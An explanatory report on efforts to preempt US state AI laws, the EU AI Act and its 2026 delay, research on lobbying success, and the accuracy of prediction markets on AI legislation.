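In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to a budget bill to stop states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May. Because it was a reconciliation bill, the Senate could pass it by simple majority, without the usual 60 votes to end debate. Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that affect the budget, which is probably why the Senate's version tied the moratorium to BEAD, a federal grant programme for broadband networks.

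Opponents organised before the House voted. On 19 May more than 140 organisations, including groups of teachers, artists and tech workers, asked House leaders to reject the provision, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Two days later Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, announced a separate letter with 77 advocacy groups. By 28 June that coalition had grown to more than 140 members, according to Encode AI (2025), one of its leaders.

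State officials also opposed preemption. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter from 260 state legislators in all 50 states, including 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The officers of the National Conference of State Legislatures criticised both the moratorium and the broadband condition (NCSL, 2025). Attorneys general from both parties joined the opposition.

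Adding up these letters would count some groups twice. Demand Progress, which organised the first one, also signed the child-safety coalition's last letter, on 30 June. The signers of that letter call themselves a coalition of over 130 organisations, but the list includes a scientist, a state legislator, a family and a newsletter, and one group appears twice. The signers still range widely, from the conservative Center for Arizona Policy and Institute for Family Studies to Greenpeace USA, the NAACP and the American Federation of Teachers.

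The letters in favour came from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published one from associations that said they represented companies of all sizes and sectors. They argued that more than 1,000 state and local bills would create a patchwork of laws and limit AI everywhere, since companies want to sell one product nationwide. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) also wrote to the Senate, as did NVCA (2025) for venture capital investors and NetChoice for internet companies. The U.S. Black Chambers (2025) published a joint letter making the case for small firms, and its signers included Women Impacting Public Policy and a national chamber for Asian American businesses.

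In the final days, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn offered a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws only if they didn't place an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. The child-safety coalition rejected it on 30 June, arguing that laws written specifically for AI burden it by design. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

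The margin probably understates the support for preemption. The House had passed the moratorium less than six weeks earlier, and Republican leaders were trying again by November. Once the compromise failed, senators had little reason to vote for a provision that was about to lose.

### What the signals pointed to before the vote

Lobbying totals favored the moratorium, which did not survive. Business dominates AI lobbying, so a forecaster might have given the industry a large resource advantage and, based on the study of 98 Washington issues, put the moratorium's chance of survival at 66%. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.44, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

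That would have misused the study, though, because its 66% includes partial wins by other routes. The industry did get something by another route about five months after the vote.

The moratorium's opponents, who won, had the broader coalition. Nearly every letter for the moratorium came from a business group, so its supporters had almost no diversity by form of organisation. The opponents included unions, parents' groups, civil rights organisations and state officials. The 260 legislators add less breadth than their number suggests, since they are all one type of signer, but their party balance gave Republican senators evidence that voting against the moratorium was politically safe in their home states.

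Expecting the status quo to hold would also have given the right forecast, though the case for it was weaker than usual. The moratorium was already in a bill that Republican leaders were determined to pass, so its opponents had to win a vote to remove it. A forecaster could reasonably have thought that the advantage had shifted to the moratorium's supporters.

Coalition breadth, the status quo and the number of organisations on record all favoured the same side, so we can't tell from this vote which of them mattered.

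### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block state AI laws, and this time they wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The provision for the Pentagon's AI committee also became law through the annual defence bill.

The opposition was larger than in the spring. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced a letter from more than 250 organisations, and the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) followed a few days later. But the proposal also had a stronger supporter in Trump, who had "thrown his weight behind the effort", according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).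 Negotiators dropped the language despite his support.

This limits what a forecaster can learn from the state cases, where the governor's position was the best guide to the outcome of bills that had already passed both chambers. A president who supports a provision can't supply the votes for it, even when his party controls Congress.

On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the BEAD broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Senate had rejected using broadband money this way in July. In November, a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) had opposed both the defence-bill moratorium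 and the planned order.

The order doesn't cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to do that. States kept legislating, and six months later they were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier AI law the following month.

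Colorado is the state where the order most plausibly had an effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, before the order existed.

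The administration began a second effort against state AI laws on 1 July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC's theory is that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law either. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether a court would rule on any of this before Congress acted.

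The industry lost in Congress twice but still got lawsuits and financial pressure against states, and perhaps a weaker law in Colorado. This was executive action rather than preemption adopted by Congress, and supporters of preemption didn't treat it as enough. In January 2026 a coalition was still asking Congress for temporary preemption, in a letter published by Independent Women (2026), a conservative advocacy group.

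### Smaller demands, similar opponents

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, and control over their own use of AI. These exceptions covered much of what the child-safety coalition had defended.

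On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, joined by two colleagues from each party. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

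The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed the state laws at stake, including part of California's watermarking law and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

Two earlier opponents of preemption still opposed it, even though the draft offered federal safety rules in return. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already run advertisements in Trahan's home state. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. Basumallik and colleagues thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should narrow the preemption and strengthen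 federal powers before passing it.

Limiting the ban to AI development hardly shrank the opposing coalition. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, signed a letter against the draft, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. In a separate letter, 203 legislators from 42 states, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, also opposed it, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise and write the legislators' letter, so the letter isn't fully independent of the group's own opposition.

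On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented this as a uniform national standard in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

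| Proposal in Congress | State laws affected | Opponents on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years (five in the compromise) | 140+ organisations, 260 state legislators | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | AI laws generally | 250+ organisations, 36 attorneys general | Negotiators dropped it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | 130+ organisations, 203 state legislators | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
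| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Americans for Responsible Innovation, unless changed | Not passed by the end of November; under revision |

The industry had greatly narrowed its demand in fourteen months. The first version would have threatened most of the 144 AI laws that states passed in 2025. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, mainly targeted the kind of frontier safety law that only three states had.

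### The accord as a way round Congress

House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among members and a president still opposed to regulation. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress might at most pass a weak measure on AI's electricity costs before November's elections.

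The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a day later. Its six signatories accepted outside evaluation, which overlaps with the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. But the companies made a promise to the president, while the bill would create a duty that regulators could enforce. The accord also didn't give the industry preemption of state laws.

The accord did let the companies tell legislators that evaluation is already happening, which could make a federal or state mandate seem less urgent. But legislators could also write the same commitments into law, since companies that have accepted them in public will find them harder to oppose. It's too early to say which effect is larger, but seven weeks after the accord, Trahan proposed a version of her bill that was worse for the industry.

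### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November, after an election that gave Democrats control of the next House, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision replaces the ban on new state obligations with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal bill and leave stronger ones in place. Illinois could keep a stricter audit rule, for example, while a state with no rules would get the federal minimum.

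Trahan hadn't released the full text by 29 November, and the summary doesn't specify who would decide that a state law is "more protective". The industry's reaction was also unclear. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raised the question of whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork they have now. CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office had quoted praising the July version, which was more favourable to CCIA's position.

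The change makes the forecasting question "Will Congress preempt state AI laws?" ambiguous. A law with floor preemption might resolve it Yes, even though the industry would have lost most of what it asked for in 2025. The resolution criteria need to specify whether a federal minimum counts or whether Congress has to block stricter state laws too.

Floor preemption also makes the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to get signed. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but their bills will have to survive a veto from a president who favours a light touch. Democrats can't enact strict rules over Trump's objection without two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump can't get a ceiling on state laws without Democratic votes in the House. Unless one side gives way, the most likely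 result for 2027 is that states keep legislating and the Justice Department keeps challenging their laws in court.

H.R. 9925 will expire with this Congress in early January, so a question tied to that bill number will almost certainly resolve No, whatever happens to the revised bill.

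## Who got what they wanted from the EU AI Act?

Neither companies nor civil society groups got everything they wanted from the EU AI Act. Companies failed to keep binding duties off general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, but negotiators limited the heaviest duties to the most powerful models. Civil society groups got a ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. In 2026 companies also got part of the delay they had requested.

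### The path of an EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation. It sends each proposal to the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and to the directly elected European Parliament. The Council and Parliament each settle their own position. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in closed talks, called trilogues, to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve.

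Most EU proposals pass. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) reports that, of 234 proposals from 2008 and 2010, the EU institutions had completed 191, 32 were still pending, and 11 had lapsed or been withdrawn. About 95% of the proposals with an outcome had therefore succeeded, whereas fewer than 5% of measures in the US Congress become law.

EU proposals fail less often than bills in Congress, largely because the Commission tests support before it publishes anything, since a failed proposal would hurt its reputation. Weak ideas that would die in committee in Washington mostly never become proposals in Brussels. Some proposals still fail, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. But for most EU proposals, it is harder to predict what the final text will contain than whether it will pass.

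### Comparing positions with the final text

Researchers usually measure success in Brussels by comparing what each group wanted with what the law requires. This shows whether a group got what it wanted, but not whether its lobbying caused the result. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse, and that a group that shaped the Commission's draft may have no reason to lobby afterwards.

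Heike Klüver studied 2,696 groups and 56 policy issues using the groups' written replies to the Commission's public consultations, as Voltolini (2013) explains in *Book Review*. A program called Wordfish estimated each reply's position from how often particular words appeared in it. Klüver then compared these positions with the Commission's initial position and the final outcome, and sorted the groups into sides.

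*The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver 2011) reports that lobbying success depended on the relative size of the opposing sides and on how salient the issue was, while the traits of individual groups had no systematic effect. *Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver 2013) adds that success depends on the information, citizen support and economic power of a whole side. Voltolini notes that the data leave out groups that lobby without answering consultations.

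*Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (Mahoney 2007) compares Washington with Brussels using interviews with 149 advocates on 47 randomly chosen issues. The issue affected advocates' success much more than the city did, but Washington tended towards winner-take-all results that favoured wealthier business interests, while in Brussels more advocates got some of what they wanted. Mahoney suggests that privately financed election campaigns explain the difference. Partial adoption is therefore a sensible default forecast for a lobbying demand in Brussels.

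### When business loses

Dür and colleagues interviewed Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and identified 112 disputed issues. On each issue, the officials placed the groups on a line from 0 to 100. They also marked the final outcome and the reversion point, which is what would apply if the institutions agreed on nothing. The researchers then calculated:

Success = |position − reversion point| − |position − outcome|

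On tyre noise, tyre and car makers wanted no tightening (0), which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit (100), and the outcome was 75. The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gained more than five points | 39% | 65% |
| Lost more than five points | 44% | 12% |
| Average score, issues with high conflict | −8.7 | 28.1 |
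| Average score, issues with low conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average score, Parliament as co-legislator | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Average score, mainly where Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business usually defends the status quo, which is the safer position in Washington but often loses in Brussels, because the Commission already expects to change the rules by the time it publishes a proposal.

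"Losing" here means that the text moved away from a group's position, and a group can lose in this sense and still end up close to the result. On the typical issue, business stood at 27, citizen groups at 100 and the outcome at 50, so the law ended up nearer to what business wanted even though citizen groups gained far more. The side that moved the text may therefore not be the side that likes the final version more.

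The Council's median position was 38 and Parliament's was 90, and the median outcome lay only about a quarter of the way from the Council to Parliament. A possible rule of thumb for forecasting content is to expect a similar split, but these are medians across very different issues, so the rule could be well off for any one of them.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Flawed methodology and assumptions behind claim business losing Brussels lobby* (2015) objects that Dür and colleagues' results rest on interviews with Commission staff. Dür and colleagues had checked 251 of the positions that officials attributed to groups against the groups' consultation replies, and found close agreement (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect). That supports the officials' account of what each group wanted, but not their judgement of where the outcome fell. Dür and colleagues' study also starts when the Commission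 publishes a proposal, so it misses any success business had in keeping ideas off the agenda.

Klüver found that the larger side did better, but Dür and colleagues found that extra allies brought no gain, and perhaps a slight loss. The results may differ because Klüver counted everyone who answered a consultation, while Dür and colleagues counted only the prominent groups that officials named, about nine per issue. Breadth may matter too, since Junk found that it helped coalitions on salient issues.

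### Two demands in the AI Act

Business tends to lose ground on laws like the AI Act, which was contested and had Parliament as a co-legislator. Members of Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments. Two demands show how the method applies to the Act.

Companies wanted light obligations for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, but the Council and Parliament added one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Parliament's June 2023 position would have made every developer of a "foundation model" assess and reduce a wide range of risks. Later that month, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed a letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for these models.

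The December 2023 deal kept binding rules. All developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Most must also document their models, with lighter terms for open-source ones. Only models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, need risk assessments and incident reports.

Digital rights groups wanted to end biometric surveillance in public places. Their petition for a European ban fell far short of the million signatures it needed, but the EU's data protection authorities also called for a ban in 2021, and Parliament voted for a full ban on live identification in 2023. The final law bans police from using live identification except to find certain victims and missing people, stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they generally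 need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Negotiators also banned the untargeted scraping of facial images and most emotion recognition at work and in schools, but exempted national security entirely.

Whether each side won depends on the starting point.

| Demand | Compared with no law | Compared with the 2021 proposal | Compared with Parliament's 2023 position |
|---|---|---|---|
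| Light duties for general-purpose models | Lost: new duties | Lost: the proposal had no such chapter | Gained: risk duties for fewer models |
| Full ban on live biometric identification | Gained: a ban with exceptions | Little change, but new bans on related practices | Lost: police exceptions returned |

Dür and colleagues would use the first comparison. By that measure, companies lost and campaigners won, as their averages would suggest. Klüver's method is closer to the second comparison. A single Wordfish score for the whole Act could also hide a group's win on one of the two demands and loss on the other.

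### The campaign for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause the next day. On 19 November it proposed a pause for high-risk systems in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI (date from Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026*).

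The omnibus moved much faster than the original Act, which took more than three years. Parliament approved it in a final vote in June 2026 by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

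The new law postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. It did not roll back any rules already in force, as the information site euaiact.com notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so they remained in force.

Months are a natural scale for the success formula. If 0 is no delay and 100 is the two years the companies requested, they scored 67 on high-risk uses, 50 on regulated products and 0 on general-purpose models. Groups that wanted no delay scored −67, −50 and 0. These scores depend on the size of the request, so if the companies had asked for four years, the 16-month delay for high-risk uses would have scored only 33. Forecasters should therefore predict the length of the delay rather than the success score.

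It's also unclear how much the letter mattered. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline before the companies wrote, then missed an extended one in August. Developers who follow such standards are legally presumed to comply, and the omnibus cites the lack of standards as a reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one had appeared. The missed deadlines might have forced a postponement even if no company had written, and the first was public, so a forecaster could have known about it.

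The companies also did not get the simpler law that many of them wanted. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The omnibus even added prohibitions on AI tools that make fake nude images of people and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

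### Two coalitions

Civil society groups also opposed the delay. More than 50 organisations and experts wrote to the Commission in July 2025, and in November more than 120 organisations, including trade unions, asked it to stop the wider omnibus package.

| | Companies seeking delay | Groups opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 40 companies | Over 120 organisations by November 2025 |
| Types | Business only | Digital rights and other advocacy groups, trade unions |
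| Position on the existing dates | Change them | Keep them |
| Support from the Commission | From November 2025, for high-risk rules | None on the delay |
| Result | 12 to 16 months' delay for high-risk rules | No delay for general-purpose models; existing bans stayed |

The larger and more varied coalition lost most of this dispute. In the United States, a similarly broad coalition defended state AI laws against preemption, and Congress twice declined to override them. Both coalitions were defending existing law. The main difference is that the American coalition could win by stopping one provision, while the European groups faced a Commission proposal, and those rarely fail. The European outcome also suggests that citizen groups do well in Brussels mainly when the Commission is on their side. In 2025 the Commission had moved towards business, at least on timing.

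### What the EU's records add

The EU has had a Transparency Register since 2011. Marshall, Bernhagen and Dür counted 5,270 registrants in September 2012 (*Interest Group Influence in the European Union*), and the number has since more than doubled. Registrants report their lobbying costs once a year, mostly in broad bands, and list the EU laws they follow. These reports are less useful for tracking spending than the quarterly American filings.

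The EU's records of lobbying meetings are more detailed than the American ones. The Commission publishes meetings that commissioners, their advisers and senior officials hold with lobbyists, with the date and topic, and members of Parliament have to publish theirs. American lobbyists name only the chamber or agency they contacted. The Commission also posts most consultation replies online, so a forecaster can read a group's position in its own words, often before the Commission has finished its proposal.

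A meeting shows that a group had access, which is weak evidence that it got what it wanted. Dür and colleagues cite research showing that business gets better access to EU institutions than citizen groups do, yet in their own data business gained less than those groups. A topic line such as "AI Act" also doesn't show which side the visitor took.

The Council is the largest gap in the public record, because national governments disclose far less about whom they meet and trilogues take place in private. But in the data from 2008 to 2010, the Council's position was closer to the typical outcome than the Commission's or Parliament's. The Council usually publishes its agreed position before trilogues begin, and this is often the most useful document for forecasting an EU law.

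## How well have prediction markets forecast technology and AI laws?

Prediction markets have a good record on large elections but hardly any record on AI laws. The two AI questions scored below both resolved No, as most questions about federal legislation do. Other AI questions attract so little money that a small order can move the price. Studies of political markets find that traders overpay for unlikely events. Since most bills are unlikely to pass, a forecaster should usually adjust the market price for an AI bill downwards, after checking exactly what the question covers.

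### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a Yes contract on a bill passing costs 30 cents. A trader who thinks the bill has a 40% chance expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average, so she buys it. Another trader, who thinks the chance is 20%, buys the opposite contract, No, for 70 cents because he expects it to pay 80. The price moves until the money on the two sides balances, and people read it as a probability, so 30 cents means a 30% chance.

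This reading is only approximate, partly because someone who stakes $10,000 affects the price more than someone who stakes $10. Fees also affect the price. On Kalshi, the largest exchange under US federal regulation, the fee for one contract is 7 cents × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026). The fee is 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents, so a trader who thinks the price is one cent off can't profit from correcting it. According to *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026), the statistician Harry Crane calculated that differences in fees put Kamala Harris's chances in 2024 anywhere from about 46% to 52% across four markets.

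Traders also need someone to trade with. Gerlacher and Cohen explain that this is usually a professional firm called a market maker, which posts prices that others can accept. Exchanges give market makers rebates and other rewards because orders otherwise sit unfilled. An obscure question about a bill may not attract any of these firms.

Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, and Kalshi both take real money. In 2025, Polymarket handled over $27 billion of trading and Kalshi handled $23.8 billion, but sport made up 37% of Polymarket's monthly volume and 81% of Kalshi's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. PredictIt, an older American exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract.

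People on Manifold trade in play money and can ask about almost anything, but a trader who spots a mispriced market gains only points. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by a research organisation, combines its forecasters' probabilities into one crowd forecast instead of running a market. This works well for unlikely events, because a forecaster can enter 1% without putting up money, while a trader betting against a 1% event has to tie up 99 cents to win 1 cent.

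### How well markets did on elections

The best recent evidence comes from the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored each day's forecasts of the presidential race from October to election day.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score, national race |
|---|---|
| Four betting markets without tight limits | 0.166 to 0.185 |
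| PredictIt | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin (polling model) | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight and The Economist (polling models) | 0.252 |

The gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests because it comes from one event. Someone who gave Donald Trump about a 59% chance every day would have scored 0.166, and someone who gave him about 50% would have scored 0.252. Trump won, so forecasters who gave him a higher chance scored better. The markets also beat the models in the seven battleground states, but those results tend to move together, so they add less evidence than seven independent races would.

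Crane and Strumpf also looked at who set Kalshi's prices, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to how their home areas voted. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris, who lost. Crane and Strumpf conclude that frequent, profit-seeking traders keep prices accurate even when most traders back the candidate they prefer. A small market on an AI bill may not have enough frequent traders to keep its price accurate.

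Kalshi's worst result fits that explanation. It opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and they drew under $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Kalshi scored 0.241 on those races, barely better than a coin flip, while FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192.

Another study seems to rank the platforms in the opposite order. Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle, and *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that they found PredictIt did better than chance on 93% of its markets, Kalshi on 78% and Polymarket on 67%. But this measure doesn't account for how far each price was from 50%. The platforms also listed different questions, and a platform that lists many questions with near-certain outcomes will look accurate.

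### Why unlikely events cost too much

Le used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to test whether events happen as often as prices imply. Political prices were too close to 50%, so likely events happened more often than their prices implied, and unlikely events happened less often. The correction is simple if we turn the price into odds:

Corrected odds = (price odds)^slope

A slope of 1 means prices need no correction, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a week before the outcome, the slope was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives corrected odds of about 4.7 to 1, or about an 83% chance.

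The table uses two other slopes from the study, 1.45 for Polymarket's political contracts on average and 1.73 for Kalshi's political contracts more than a month before the outcome.

| Price | Corrected chance, slope 1.45 | Corrected chance, slope 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 13 cents | 6% | 4% |
| 30 cents | 23% | 19% |
| 70 cents | 77% | 81% |

These corrections leave out a second term in Le's formula, which shifts all prices up or down. They also come from a mix of political questions, many about elections. Kalshi's contracts on the Trump administration, which are closer to policy, had slopes from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. When the slope is below 1, the correction reverses and low-priced contracts are underpriced. For an AI bill, the direction of the adjustment is therefore more reliable than its size.

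Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found the same tendency in about 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. People who bought political contracts for under 10 cents and held them until the market resolved would have lost 16% on average weighting each market equally, or 46% weighting each dollar equally. Buyers of political contracts at 90 cents or more would have gained between 1% and 1.5%.

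In October 2026, Polymarket put the chance of the Clarity Act, a bill on rules for cryptocurrency markets, becoming law at 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). If buyers at that price lose 16% to 46% of their money, the true chance is more like 3% or 4%. Those loss rates are averages over thousands of contracts, so they are weak evidence about any one contract.

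The bias also depends on how researchers weight the questions. Across all subjects, cheap contracts lost 6% when each question counted equally but gained 4% when each group of related questions counted once. Some groups contain dozens of questions, such as one for each candidate in a race, and cheap contracts in those groups tended to do worse. This matters for bills because a question about a single law usually stands alone.

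Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't settle on a cause for the overpricing. A natural explanation is that betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. But they found that the losses were no smaller in markets where sellers needed less cash, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

### The record on AI laws

The table gives the latest available prices for five questions on AI laws. Two have known outcomes, and for the other three the table shows what the score would be.

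| Question | Platform | Price or forecast | Trading | Outcome or deadline | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% at close | No money | No | 0.0001 |
| US enacts AI safety bill in 2025 | Polymarket | Under 1% near close | $110,000 to $129,000 | No | Under 0.0001 |
| US enacts AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 30% on 18 May 2026, later 13% | About $99,000 | 31 December 2026 | 0.09 and 0.017 if No |
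| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Manifold | 38% in November 2025 | 725 units of play money | 3 January 2027 | 0.14 if No |
| AI data-centre moratorium before 2027 | Polymarket | About 93% in spring 2026 | $38,162 | 31 December 2026 | 0.005 if Yes, 0.86 if No |

The first row comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*. For the second, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* lists $128,900 of trading, while Struct, which also tracks Polymarket, lists $110,000 from 499 traders. The two sites probably count trades differently.

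Both resolved questions have nearly perfect scores, but those scores are based on closing prices. By late December 2025, it was already clear that Congress was unlikely to regulate AI in the few days left. Prices from a month or six months earlier would be a much better test of foresight.

The table has no rows for SB 1047, the 2025 moratorium, the TikTok sale law, the Kids Online Safety Act, the Take It Down Act on intimate images, the GENIUS Act on digital currencies or the EU AI Act. Scoring forecasts for these would require market prices archived before lawmakers decided each one. At least four of the seven became law, but both resolved rows in the table ended in No, so someone who gave every AI law a 0% chance would have a perfect score. The table therefore can't show how well markets forecast that a law is about to pass, which is harder and more useful than forecasting that one will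 fail.

### What a market with $1,900 of orders can tell us

On 12 November 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether a federal AI safety bill would be enacted before 2027. On 18 May 2026 the price was 30 cents, up three cents in a week, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. Traders had exchanged $98,200 since November, but open orders totaled only $1,900, and nobody had traded that day.

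Orrery's undated alert *The market moved* records a fall of seven cents to 23 cents in 24 hours and shows a volume of $151.51. MEXC's *Polymarket traders bet 13% on US AI safety bill by 2027* then gave a price of 13 cents and about $99,000 in total trading. The MEXC article must have been written between late May and early July, since it describes the Illinois safety bill as waiting for the governor's signature.

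The price fell by 17 cents while the total volume rose by around $1,000. The price may have fallen because a law had become less likely, but one trader changing their mind or wanting their money back could also have caused it. By comparison, traders had put more than $2.4 million into a market on whether the United States would acquire Greenland in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026).

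Informed traders had little reason to correct the price in May. A trader who put the true chance at 5% would have expected a "No" contract bought at 70 cents to pay 95 cents on average, a gain of 36% in seven months. But her buying would have raised the price. Even if she could have spent $1,900 at 70 cents, her expected profit would have been under $700, which is little for the work of following every AI bill in Congress.

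Trading volume can also make a market look bigger than it is. Gerlacher and Cohen point out that exchanges often count the full $1 value of a contract each time it changes hands, so a trader who risks five cents can add a dollar to the reported volume.

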